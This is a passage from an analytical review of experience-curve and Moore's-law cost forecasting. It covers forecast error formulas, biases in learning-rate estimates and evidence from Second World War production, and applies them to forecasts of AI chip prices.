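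The 2006 report did not test Moore's law, but a 2008 journal version did. According to Lafond and colleagues, that version found experience curves vastly superior to a time trend. Neither they nor Nagy and colleagues found such a large advantage in their own studies.

Differences in data and scoring probably explain much of the disagreement. The 2006 sample had only about a dozen technologies, so a few whose production grew unevenly could decide the outcome, and it over-represented technologies that were still growing. Measuring the horizon in doublings also favours Wright's law, because every one-doubling forecast extrapolates the same distance along the experience curve, while a time-trend forecast may span two years for one technology and six for another. The near-tie deserves more weight, since it appeared in a sample about five times as large and again under a different statistical method.

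### How large an error to expect

A ranking of rules does not tell a forecaster how wrong the best one is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for Moore's law. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost − m + noise

Here m is the average yearly rate of decline. If costs fall unusually fast one year, the gain is permanent, and the next forecast starts from the new level. Nagy and colleagues had instead drawn a trend line through the whole history and extended it, so their forecasts could begin well above or below the latest known cost. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

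If a forecaster estimates m from n yearly changes and looks h years ahead, the expected squared error in log cost is

σ² × (h + h²/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly noise. The first term, h, comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly. The term h²/n comes from error in the estimated trend. It grows with the square of the horizon because a mistake of one percentage point a year becomes ten points after ten years.

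Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, using only six years of data for each forecast to make as many forecasts as possible. Of the resulting 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good and bad years come in runs. When they allowed each year's noise to carry over partly into the next, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual spread. Longer histories also gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes that they tested in detail, whereas older data would have made forecasts worse if trends had shifted often.

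Two features of the data make this success less impressive. The paper started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full history, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to remove. Long series also supply far more forecasts than short ones. Under the paper's counting rule, the 79-year record for American milk accounts for about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts, although weighting every technology equally did not qualitatively change the results.

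The formula is useful for judging the trend in AI chips. Epoch AI's series on the price-performance of the average dollar spent covers just under three years. In a random walk, the best estimate of the trend depends only on the first and last observations, because the changes between them add up to the total change. On that assumption, the 40% a year calculated from the first and last quarters is a better estimate than the 49% from the fitted curve. Over ten years, price-performance would rise 29-fold at the lower rate, compared with 54-fold at the higher one.

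The error around either figure is large. With h = 10 and n = 2.75, future shocks contribute 10 to the bracket and error in the estimated trend contributes 36. If AI chips are as noisy as transistors were (σ = 0.24), one standard deviation is a factor of about five in either direction, and runs of good and bad years would widen that range. With 37 yearly changes, as in the transistor record, error in the trend would contribute less than 3.

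### Wright against Moore on equal terms

Lafond and colleagues then gave Wright's law the same treatment. They took the 53 technologies, dropped DNA sequencing because it had no production data and electric ranges because their production had not grown, and kept 51. Their version of the rule relates yearly changes:

change in log cost = −w × growth of cumulative production + noise

They again used six years of data for most forecasts and looked up to 20 years ahead. The expected squared error is

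σ² × (h + (sum of future growth)² ÷ (sum of squared past growth))

The growth figures are the yearly growth rates of cumulative production, and σ is now the noise that Wright's law leaves unexplained.

If cumulative production always grows at the same rate g, future growth over h years sums to h × g, and the squares of past growth over n years sum to n × g². The fraction becomes (h × g)² ÷ (n × g²), which simplifies to h²/n, the same formula as for Moore's law.

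The two rules also give the same individual forecasts, and therefore the same errors. By Sahal's identity, the fitted w is the average yearly fall in cost divided by g, so multiplying it by g gives back Moore's forecast.

Uneven growth in production experience makes Wright's law forecasts more accurate if the law is correct. Suppose experience grew by 10% and 50% in alternate years instead of by a steady 30%. A forecaster could then see whether costs fell faster in the 50% years, which would make the estimate of w more precise. With ten years of data and a ten-year horizon, the formula gives an expected squared error about 15% lower than with steady growth.

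Cumulative production rarely grows unevenly, because adding up each year's output smooths out the swings. A 20% drop in one year's output barely affects a total built up over decades. The smoothing is strongest in slow-growing industries, where one year's output is a small part of the total, and weaker in fast-growing ones such as chips.

In the vast majority of cases, forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate overall, with its clearest advantage at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. For solar modules, the two rules gave yearly declines of 0.1209 and 0.1213 in log cost, and the prediction interval was slightly narrower under Wright's law.

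This result agrees with the 2013 comparison, so the near-tie holds whether the researcher fits levels or yearly changes. It is not an independent replication, however, because most of the data in both studies came from the same Santa Fe Institute database. Its series came from published experience curves, which probably overrepresent technologies that improved.

### Transistors, memory and disk drives

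Hardware should offer a better test than most products, because its cumulative production grew fast enough to vary noticeably from year to year. The table shows the yearly noise each rule left unexplained in Lafond and colleagues' full records. The last two columns show one standard deviation of error in a ten-year forecast, calculated from those figures using the formula for steady growth and ignoring runs of good and bad years.

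| Technology | Noise, Moore | Noise, Wright | Ten-year error, Moore | Ten-year error, Wright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.240 | 0.226 | factor of 2.4 | factor of 2.2 |
| DRAM | 0.383 | 0.380 | factor of 3.9 | factor of 3.9 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.314 | 0.364 | factor of 3.5 | factor of 4.2 |

Wright's law does a little better for transistors, Moore's law does better for disk drives, and the two tie for DRAM. Moore's law also does better for laser diodes, with noise of 0.202 compared with 0.227 for Wright's law. For disk drives, costs did not fall correspondingly faster in years when production grew unusually fast, so adding production data made the fit worse. The disk drive data cover only 19 years, about half as long as the data for transistors and DRAM.

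These cases give AI hardware modellers little reason to prefer either rule on its forecasting record, but they show how uncertain hardware forecasts are under both. Extrapolating the transistor trend for ten years gives a 145-fold fall in cost, with a one-standard-deviation range from about 60-fold to 340-fold. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are generally noisier, and hardware improved faster than almost everything else in their data.

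None of these series measures computation per dollar, which also depends on a chip's design, its number format and the seller's margin.

### Comparisons with experts

A modeller could ask engineers what they expect instead of using either rule. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested this on the six energy technologies that had the necessary data. They compared experts' forecasts with forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws, made as of various past years, and checked both against actual 2019 costs.

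The two rules gave central forecasts that were closer to the actual costs than the experts' forecasts, and their uncertainty ranges contained those costs more often. The experts also tended to give narrower ranges for 2030 than the rules did, which suggests the experts are overconfident if the earlier pattern continues.

Almost every forecast that Meng and colleagues tested underestimated progress, whichever method produced it. Farmer and Lafond had found that costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than Moore's law predicted at horizons beyond about 11 years. The results may differ because Meng and colleagues scored every forecast against a single year, after a decade in which several energy technologies had become much cheaper together. One of the researchers says in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the technologies were correlated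 and that the finding needs more research. Six related cases are too few to justify a general correction for pessimism in chip price forecasts.

Experts sometimes err towards optimism too. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They recommend using expert opinion alongside extrapolation, partly because extrapolation can be tested on past data to measure its error rate, while experts' error rates are seldom known.

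Later work has mostly applied or extended these methods. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way et al., 2022) used probabilistic cost forecasts to estimate what different energy systems would cost, and concluded that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) surveys a decade of this research at Oxford. It also cites work in progress on how predictably technologies spread, which forecasters need to know when they use Wright's law.

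### The advantage of knowing future production

Wright's law gives the cost at a given level of cumulative production, so forecasting the cost in a particular year also requires a forecast of production. The contests avoided this problem by using actual production figures. Alberth avoided it by forecasting the cost at the next doubling of production, without specifying when that doubling would occur.

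This is a considerable advantage. If a forecaster in the transistor industry had misjudged the growth of cumulative production by 10 percentage points a year for ten years, that mistake alone would have made the cost forecast wrong by a factor of 2.3, assuming an exponent of 0.85. That is about as much as all the other errors in the table combined.

On the same figures, if errors about production are unrelated to the other errors, Wright's law forecasts transistor costs slightly better than Moore's law only when the production forecast is typically within about 3 percentage points a year. For disk drives, Moore's law forecasts better even when the production forecast is perfect. Few forecasters could promise to be within 3 points for AI chips during a boom. Farmer and Lafond also suspected, from exploratory work, that production departs from exponential growth more often than cost does.

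Lafond and colleagues therefore consider Moore's law simpler than Wright's law and almost as accurate when business continues as usual. They prefer Wright's law for decisions about production, such as whether to subsidise a technology, provided that production does lower costs. A growth model in which AI raises chip purchases also depends on how a change in production affects costs. Forecasting contests in which production mostly grew steadily offer little evidence about that effect.

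### The missing test of research spending

None of the six rules in the 2013 comparison included research spending. Lafond and colleagues list this omission as a limitation of their study, and Meng and colleagues based their forecasts only on deployment or time. The near-tie between Wright's and Moore's laws is therefore no evidence against the research-driven rule.

Economists had already proposed a way to include research. In the two-factor learning curve that Alberth describes, unit cost depends on both cumulative production and cumulative research spending, R:

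c = constant × X^(−b) × R^(−d)

Here b and d measure how strongly cost responds to each. Alberth did not test this version, because companies publish little about their research spending. Research can also take years to affect costs, so a forecaster has to guess the delay. Maya Papineau's study of wind and solar power, which Alberth cites, got disappointing results when it used research to explain past costs.

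Farmer and Lafond expected that adding data on research, production or patents would improve forecasts. That may prove right with longer records, but the two-driver rules in the 2013 comparison showed that an extra parameter can make forecasts worse when the data series is short.

A fair test of the research-driven rule would need no extra parameter, because with λ = 1 the rule has the same form as Wright's law. A researcher could replace cumulative production with cumulative research in the method of Lafond and colleagues and score the forecasts the same way. The main obstacle is finding research budgets for individual technologies. Even with those data, the test would be informative only if research had grown unevenly, because steady growth would again produce the same forecasts as Moore's law.

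## Why is it hard to tell from cost histories what drives progress?

A growth model needs an estimate of how much chip prices fall because people buy more chips. A cost history records only how much chips cost at each level of cumulative production. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) distinguishes three reasons why this record may not reveal the effect of buying more. Costs may fall because of something the researcher's equation leaves out, such as a better material developed in another industry (omitted causes). Falling prices may raise production, instead of production lowering prices (reverse causality). And production, research and time may all grow so steadily that a researcher who includes all three in one equation cannot estimate their separate effects precisely (collinearity).

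### A learning curve without learning

Matt Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* gives an example. Suppose the cost of solar panels falls 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production, and each 20% price cut doubles demand. The industry has made 0.4 megawatts of panels so far, 0.2 of them in the latest two years. It makes 0.4 megawatts in the next two years and 0.8 in the two after that. Cumulative production therefore doubles every two years, from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1.6 megawatts, and costs fall 20% with each doubling. The data fit a learning curve perfectly, even though making more panels would not have lowered the cost.

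Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out what happens when production causes some of the progress but not all of it. The model has two equations, both in continuous growth rates. Unit cost falls at the rate

m = h + b × g

Here g is the growth rate of cumulative production and b is the true experience exponent. Outside progress, h, is the yearly fall in cost from everything else, including research, economies of scale and inventions in other industries. Production grows at the rate

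g = ε × m + z

where ε (epsilon) is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1%. Demand also grows at a rate z for other reasons, such as rising incomes. The model assumes that prices fall as fast as costs. It can use the same g in both equations because, under steady growth, production and cumulative production grow at the same rate.

Substituting each equation into the other gives

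m = (h + b × z) ÷ (1 − ε × b)

g = (ε × h + z) ÷ (1 − ε × b)

A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production on logarithmic scales measures the slope, m/g. The denominators cancel:

measured exponent w = (h + b × z) ÷ (ε × h + z)

Nordhaus considers an industry where the price elasticity of demand is 1, outside progress lowers costs by 1% a year, and demand grows by 4% a year for reasons other than price. If production has no effect on cost (b = 0), the measured exponent is still 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, which implies a learning rate of 13%. If b is 0.25, the measured exponent is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so a researcher would report a learning rate of 24% when the true one is 16%.

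Subtracting b from the measured exponent gives the bias:

bias = h × (1 − ε × b) ÷ (ε × h + z)

The bias is zero only if there is no outside progress or if ε × b is exactly 1. When outside progress lowers costs, the bias is upward as long as ε × b is below 1, which is also required for steady growth. A 1% fall in cost raises sales by ε%, and those sales lower cost by a further ε × b%. If that second fall is as large as the first, later falls don't shrink either, and growth never becomes steady. So in any market with steady growth, the measured exponent is too high unless outside forces leave costs unchanged or push them up.

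Nordhaus's 2009 text has this inequality backwards. It says that ε × b should be above 1 when the elasticity is below 4, but with b = 0.25 the product is then below 1. Nordhaus (2011), a summary under the same title, repeats the error. The equations and both numerical examples are correct, and the journal version, Nordhaus (2014), keeps the conclusion that estimates are generally too high.

The size of the bias depends on why production grew. If demand growth from causes other than price were 40% a year instead of 4%, an industry with a true exponent of 0.25 would have a measured one of 0.27. Experience curves are therefore most trustworthy where demand grew for reasons unrelated to price, which is why economists value evidence from wartime production. If there is no learning and demand grows only because prices fall, the apparent learning curve is the demand curve with its axes swapped,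 and the formula reduces to 1/ε. In Clancy's example the elasticity is about 3.1, which gives a measured exponent of 0.32, equivalent to a 20% learning rate.

In Nordhaus's model, the bias comes from leaving out progress other than learning, and the response of demand to price slightly reduces it. In his industry without learning, where the true exponent is zero, the measured exponent would rise from 0.2 to 0.25 if the elasticity of demand were zero. A researcher therefore could not escape the bias by studying a product whose buyers ignore its price.

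The model also shows how little the transistor record reveals about cause. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, transistor costs fell at a rate of 0.498 a year and cumulative production grew at 0.582. With an illustrative elasticity of 1, z equals the growth rate of spending, which was 0.084. Each row below reproduces that history exactly:

| True exponent b | Outside progress h | Past yearly fall in log cost | Yearly fall if spending grows 10 points faster |
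|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The measured exponent is 0.86 in all three cases. A modeller who treats it as the effect of production makes a slightly more extreme assumption than the one in the bottom row.

### Adding time to the equation

Estimating outside progress and learning together, by including both time and cumulative production, can give implausible results. Nordhaus tried this on the productivity of American business from 1948 to 2007. With time alone, productivity grew 1.05% a year. With cumulative output alone, the exponent was 0.278, a learning rate of 18%. With both, the exponent rose to 2.149, a learning rate of 77%. Cumulative output grew a little under 4% a year, so that exponent implies that learning raised productivity by about 8% a year while the passage of time lowered it by about 7%. This kind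 of overfitting made the combined rule fail in forecasting contests.

Nordhaus then ran the test on 34 American industries, from farming to computers. Without a time trend, only 4 of the 34 exponents fell between 0 and 0.5, the range he considers plausible. The median was 1.16 and the highest was 10.1. The estimates with a time trend were almost uncorrelated with those without one, with a correlation of 0.009.

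This test is less favorable to experience curves than a test on chips would be, because most of the industries were broad and mature. An exponent becomes very large when costs fall steadily but cumulative production barely grows, as happened with milk. But the exponents for transistors, computer memory and disk drives are also all above 0.5.

Collinearity is severe because cumulative production grows so smoothly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer give a formula for how smoothly. If production follows a random walk with average growth g and a standard deviation of σ, the growth of cumulative production has a standard deviation of about

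σ × √tanh(g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. At 5% average growth, about 16% of the swings survive. At 58%, the rate for transistors, about 53% do, so even a fast-growing product loses almost half of the useful variation.

A time trend can also mislead when costs follow a random walk. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* shows that regressing a random walk with no trend on time makes time appear to explain about 44% of its variation, however long the record. Two unrelated random walks can also appear correlated after a researcher removes a trend from each. Nordhaus's productivity data show a sign of this problem. In the equation with cumulative output alone, the correlation between one year's error and the next was 0.89, so the sixty years of data contained far fewer than sixty independent observations.

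Researchers can avoid these false correlations by working with yearly changes, called first differences:

change in log cost = −h − b × growth of cumulative production + noise

Outside progress, h, is now the constant in the equation, and the estimate of b depends on whether costs fell faster in years when experience grew faster. If experience grew at a perfectly steady rate, it would therefore be impossible to separate h from b.

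Lafond and colleagues used first differences in their forecasts but left out the constant. Their published averages allow a rough estimate of the effect of including it. For transistors, the exponent falls from 0.85 to about 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.3, so experience might explain almost none of the fall in cost or all of it. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 350 years of equally variable data. For laser diodes, whose production grew much more unevenly, the exponent falls from 0.27 to about 0.12, in which case experience would account for only a third of the fall in cost.

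More frequent observations sometimes help separate the effects of time and experience. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite Levitt, List and Syverson's study of a car factory, in which the estimated effects on defects had opposite signs in weekly data but not in the larger daily dataset. Chip researchers could look for monthly factory records, but splitting a smooth yearly series into twelve parts would add little information.

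### When low prices raise sales

Even a record long enough to separate experience from time would not remove the effect of prices on sales. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe a 2012 simulation in which Thompson demonstrated this. In the simulated industry, buyers responded to price, and cost depended only on time and on random shocks that persisted from one period to the next. A regression of cost on cumulative production still found an effect of experience.

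Suppose a lucky discovery makes a product 10% cheaper than its trend for several years. Buyers purchase more of it, so cumulative production rises above its own trend. A researcher then sees low costs alongside high cumulative production, though the discovery caused both. The effect has to last, because one cheap month hardly changes a total built up over many years. Controlling for a time trend would not solve the problem, because the discovery moved costs away from the trend. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of production's effect on costs more precise, but it would still be wrong.

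Chip prices can cause the same confusion because they include large and variable profit margins. If competition cuts a seller's margin, the price falls and sales rise, and a researcher without cost data could mistake this for learning. During a shortage, by contrast, strong demand raises both prices and production, so production appears to lower costs less than it does.

The standard remedy for reverse causality is an instrumental variable, something that changes production but affects cost only through production. The researcher uses only the part of production growth that the instrument predicts, which excludes growth caused by falling costs. *Bending the learning curve* (Witajewski-Baltvilks, Verdolini and Tavoni, 2015) reports that earlier researchers had suggested using instruments to estimate learning rates, and that one study had used an instrument for cost to estimate how cost affects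 installed capacity.

A good instrument is hard to find. For graphics chips, one candidate is the price of a cryptocurrency mined with them, since a rise would increase demand for reasons unrelated to the cost of making chips. But a mining boom would also give chip companies more money for research, which would also affect costs. The estimate would then combine the effect of production with that of the research the extra sales paid for. An AI growth model may well need that combined effect, but the estimate could not show whether practice in the factory lowers costs.

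### Adding research to the equation

Energy economists have tried to separate the effects of production and research with the two-factor learning curve. Its exponent b measures the effect of cumulative production with research held constant, and d measures the effect of the stock of research knowledge, R, with production held constant. Researchers often measure R by adding up public research spending, which would be a poor measure for chips because it leaves out the research that chip companies fund themselves.

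Jamasb (2007) estimated both exponents for a range of energy technologies and found that simple experience curves overstate the effect of production, especially for newer technologies. This would be expected if research had grown alongside production, since a simple curve includes the effect of research in its estimate for production. It is less certain which of the two matters more. *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves*, an earlier working paper (Jamasb 2006), generally found higher learning rates for production than for research, while the 2007 article generally found the opposite. Both versions found little scope for substituting one for the other, so extra production would not easily make up for a cut in research.

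Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007), in *Empirical challenges in the use of learning curves*, compared several versions of the equation on wind power in four western European countries. The learning rates differed significantly between versions. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that adding a time trend greatly reduced the estimated effect of production in some versions. In those that also included research, the trend mostly reduced the estimated effect of research and left that of production fairly stable. This can happen even if research caused the progress, because a linear time trend can substitute for a knowledge stock that grows smoothly.

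The researcher also has to decide how long research takes to affect costs and how fast old knowledge loses its value. A common way to build the stock is

R this year = (1 − δ) × R last year + research spending L years ago

where δ (delta) is the yearly rate of depreciation and L is the lag in years. If spending has always grown at the same rate, R grows at that rate for any δ and L, so every choice fits the data equally well and gives the same d. The choices affect the estimate only when spending changes course.

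Suppose research spending has long grown 5% a year. The research stock is then worth 20 years of current spending without depreciation, or 6.7 years with depreciation of 10% a year. Now suppose the industry spends an extra year's budget, and costs end up 3% lower than they would have been. The extra spending raised the stock by 5% if there is no depreciation and by 15% if there is, so the researcher estimates d at about 0.6 or about 0.2 from the same data. Assuming the wrong lag causes a different error. If research takes five years to pay off but the researcher assumes it works at once, costs seem not to respond to the extra spending, and then to fall later for no apparent reason.

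Depreciation also changes the forecast. Without it, progress on a constant research budget slows but never stops. If 10% of the stock of knowledge loses its value each year, the stock stops growing when it reaches ten times the yearly budget, and research-driven progress stops too. Experience may also fade. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found that it did in the production of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, so cumulative production may overstate how much a manufacturer still knows.

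Even with perfect data, holding research constant would hide part of production's effect on costs if higher sales lead companies to do more research, because research is then one of the ways in which production lowers costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a study of the chemical industry by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, in which the products whose costs followed production most closely were also those with research projects to improve how they were made. For such products, b in the two-factor curve could be close to zero even if a surge in demand would lower costs a great deal. A modeller who used b alone to predict the effect of a surge would then miss most of it. To capture the full effect, the model also needs an equation for how research responds to sales.

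### Whether a proxy is good enough

Energy modellers reply that they use experience curves to forecast costs, not to explain them, and that cumulative production may be a good proxy for the true causes. Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues accept part of this argument and work out when it holds.

They imagine a renewable technology whose cost depends on research and not at all on production. A higher energy price encourages both research and installation. When the energy price rises 10%, installed capacity grows 20% and the cost falls 1%, so a modeller measures a learning exponent of 0.05. The government then introduces a tax that raises the energy price by 20%. The modeller correctly predicts that capacity will grow 40% and, using the exponent, that costs will fall 2%. The exponent gives the right forecast even though production has no effect on cost, because capacity and research respond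 to the energy price in the same proportions as before.

The method fails if some of the past fall in cost was due to luck. In another example, the energy price rises 10% while a chance discovery lowers the cost by 10%. The price rise and the cheaper technology each add 20% to capacity, for a total of 40%, so the modeller measures an exponent of 0.25. Later, a tax raises the energy price by 20%, which again increases capacity by 40%. The modeller expects costs to fall 10%, but they do not fall because no new discovery has occurred.

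It also fails if growth starts to have different causes. Suppose that, in the world where only research matters, the government subsidises installation directly without changing the energy price. Capacity grows but research doesn't, so costs don't fall as predicted. Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues therefore require a constant relationship between the causes inside the model and those outside it. They call this highly restrictive, since modellers mostly use these models to study changes in policy. An AI boom in which chip sales outran research would violate the same condition.

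The estimated exponent can also be too low if installed capacity varies for reasons the model leaves out, because the extra variation hides part of the relationship with cost. Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues developed a method that is robust to both this problem and reverse causality. It gave a higher learning rate than the ordinary regression for solar panels and almost the same one for wind turbines. Nordhaus's finding of upward bias applies to steady growth with outside progress, so a modeller can't correct every published learning rate by reducing it.

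A proxy is riskier in a model that chooses how much to produce. If each extra unit lowers future costs, the model subtracts that saving from the unit's cost today. Nordhaus calculated the error for a measured exponent of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5% a year, when all of the progress actually comes from causes other than production. The model then understates the full cost of another unit by 39% to 51%, depending on how fast production grows. An AI growth model would have the same error if its investors bought chips early to make later ones cheaper.

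## What happens when production, research and time stop moving together?

To measure how much production lowers costs, a researcher needs a period in which production changed for reasons unrelated to cost and did not grow at a steady rate. The Second World War came unusually close to meeting both conditions. American munitions output rose sharply, levelled off and fell within about five years, and the armed forces ordered mainly according to what they needed at the front. Records from the period suggest that production does lower costs and accounted for very roughly half of the total fall in costs. They contain much less information about the effect of research, for which the evidence comes from a few studies of other industries.

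### Orders that did not depend on cost

US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied the war because price had so little influence on what the government bought. In 1940 price was one of twelve criteria for placing contracts. The March 1942 list had three: speed of delivery, keeping the best facilities for the most difficult items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. Factories were also often working at full capacity, so the government could not always move its orders to whichever producer had become cheapest.

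In Nordhaus's two-equation model of experience curves, this means that the price elasticity of demand is zero. Lower costs then do not affect production, which removes reverse causality.

Production also grew unevenly enough to separate the effects of experience and time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and output peaked at 400 a month that September. It had dropped sharply by the following spring and never fully recovered, yet the labour needed for each vehicle kept falling almost continuously. Across the study's data, the correlation between cumulative production and time ranged from 0.59 to 0.86. This is still high, but in an equation with only those two drivers, a correlation of 0.86 roughly doubles the standard error of each estimate, while one of 0.99 multiplies it by seven.

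Demand depended partly on cost. If two types of plane could do the same job, the government may have ordered more of the cheaper one, and a supplier that performed well could expect further orders. In both cases, fast improvement would have raised production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer think the effect was limited, because an army needs planes, ships and ammunition together and can't substitute one for another. Most manufacturing firms were also doing war work already, so the government had little choice of supplier.

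### Three sets of wartime records

The study combines three sets of data, because its authors could not find monthly costs for individual products:

| Data | Coverage | Measure of cost | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 152 series: 124 for aircraft, 23 for Ford products, 5 for ships | Hours of labour per unit | Monthly, 1940–45 |
| Unit costs | 523 military products | Total cost per unit | One early and one late, 1942–45 |
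| Contract prices | 10 indices for the War Department and its branches | Prices in government contracts | Monthly, 1942–45 |

The unit costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. They cover the widest range of products but give only two costs for each. The labour data follow each product more closely but leave out the cost of materials and machinery.

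To calculate cumulative production, the researchers also had to estimate how much the country had made before the war. They used historical statistics to estimate this as a multiple of wartime production. Lafond had assumed steady earlier growth for civilian technologies, but wartime growth was too abnormal for that assumption. The multiple was about 0.2 for aircraft, since the country had built some 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, and about 2 for trucks. The main analysis of labour hours makes no such correction, because most of those series describe individual factories, many of which started late.

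### Experience and time in roughly equal parts

The main equation again splits the fall in log cost into outside progress, h, and the experience exponent, b, times the growth of cumulative production. These are the estimates, with all rates per month:

| | Labour hours | Unit costs | Contract prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in cost | 6.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Growth of cumulative production | 20.1% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
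| Exponent if the equation leaves out h | 0.253 | 0.098 | 0.189 |
| Exponent b | 0.217 | 0.055 | 0.106 |
| Outside progress h | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of the fall due to outside progress | 33% | 60% | 54% |

Labour hours fell by 6.6% a month. Experience accounts for 4.4 percentage points of that fall, or two thirds, calculated by multiplying b by the growth of cumulative production. Outside progress accounts for the other 2.2 points. Experience accounts for 40% of the fall in unit costs and 46% of the fall in contract prices. In the published version of the study, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) conclude that experience and outside progress mattered in roughly similar proportions.

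The exponents correspond to learning rates of 14%, 4% and 7%. The first two are statistically significant, while the third, for contract prices, falls just short of significance at the 5% level. The current month's output had almost no effect on cost when added to the equation. This agrees with the forecasting contests, in which Goddard's rule, based on annual production alone, did worst at short horizons.

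A split like this would greatly change what an AI growth model predicts. The measured exponent for transistor costs is 0.86, but perhaps only half of it, 0.43, reflects an effect of production. In that case, if spending on transistors had grown 10 percentage points a year faster and the elasticity of demand were 1, the yearly fall in log cost would have risen from 0.50 to 0.57. With the full exponent, it would have risen to 1.09. Halving the exponent removes about seven eighths of the effect of extra spending because each round of lower prices and higher sales is weaker. This is only an illustration, since the wartime split may not apply to chips.

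### How firm the split is

The standard errors understate the uncertainty, because the split depends on choices about how to set up the equation. Here are three versions for labour hours. The shares in the last two rows are simple arithmetic on the published estimates:

| Version | Exponent b | Outside progress per month | Share due to outside progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly changes in cost and experience | 0.217 | 2.2% | 33% |
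| Levels of cost and experience | 0.304 | 0.4% | about 6% |
| Monthly changes, with experience lagged by a month | 0.109 | 3.6% | about 55% |

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer prefer monthly changes because errors in the levels equation persist strongly from one month to the next, and because they expect a change in experience to cause a change in cost. These are good reasons, but it is not obvious whether this month's labour hours should depend on experience up to this month or only up to last month, and that choice alone halves the exponent.

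The estimate for contract prices is even more fragile. The main equation assumes that outside progress was equally fast in every branch of the War Department. In the *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”* (2021), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer let each branch have its own rate. The exponent for labour hours barely changed, but the one for contract prices fell from 0.106 to −0.004, with a standard error of 0.083. The data are too noisy to rule out either zero or the original value.

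Doubling or halving all the estimates of pre-war production would not fundamentally change the results for contract prices. If the true figures were twenty times lower, however, outside progress would explain the entire fall in those prices. The researchers consider an error that large very unlikely.

Allowing for forgetting raises outside progress's share of the fall in labour hours from 33% to 46%. This assumes the rate of forgetting that best fits the equation, at which producers lose 9% of their accumulated experience every month and keep about a third after a year. But Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used more detailed records from wartime shipyards and found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and possibly none.

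"Outside" progress here means progress unrelated to a product's own production, so it could still have come from the war. If making one bomber taught the industry how to make others, or if mobilisation improved the supply of parts for everyone, the time trend would include those gains. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer tried adding total war production to the equation, but its effect was inconsistent across the three datasets. Similarly, progress in AI chips that seems unrelated to sales of one chip may depend on sales of all chips, in which case a boom large enough to raise the total could speed it up.

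### Differences between products

The researchers ran separate regressions for the 118 labour series with at least ten cost observations. The exponents varied widely around the average, partly because the products really differed and partly because the series were short. Prices paid by the Quartermaster Corps, a War Department branch that bought clothing and other common goods, rose even as production accumulated, and the researchers excluded this branch from the combined estimate. For medical and chemical supplies, adding a time trend reversed the sign of the exponent.

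Nordhaus found almost no correlation (0.009) between the exponents estimated with and without a time trend for American industries. The correlation was 0.37 for the wartime labour series, so the wartime data contain more information about individual products, but it fell to 0.16 when the researchers corrected for pre-war production. Even this natural experiment therefore estimated an average exponent much better than the exponent for a particular product, which is the one a chip modeller needs.

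One explanation for the variation is the complexity of a product's design. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a theory in which engineers improve a product by trial and error, one part at a time. If changing one part requires changing several others, the change is less likely to improve the whole product, and costs fall more slowly. Clancy describes a related simulation in which a factory has 100 subprocesses and changing one also alters the productivity of four others. Most experiments help at first, when most subprocesses are mediocre, but later a gain in one subprocess usually causes a loss in another. The simulated costs roughly follow an experience curve for much of the product's life. The factory makes the same amount in every period, so the curve can't be the result of falling prices raising production.

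During the war, military factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, and separate modification centres fitted the weapons, which changed more often. Wartime exponents therefore measure how quickly manufacturers learned to make the same product more cheaply. AI chips, by contrast, get cheaper per operation largely because companies replace them with new designs made by new processes. The closest counterpart to the wartime evidence is the fall in the cost of one chip design over its production run. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer mention the same limitation, since many of the experience curves that matter for policy today span successive designs.

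### Liberty ships and the cost of machinery

Labour hours can fall without any learning if each worker gets more or better machinery. This was a particular problem for measuring learning in shipbuilding. American yards built almost 2,500 Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, between the end of 1941 and the end of 1944. A 1965 study by Rapping attributed the large fall in labour per ship to learning by workers and organisations.

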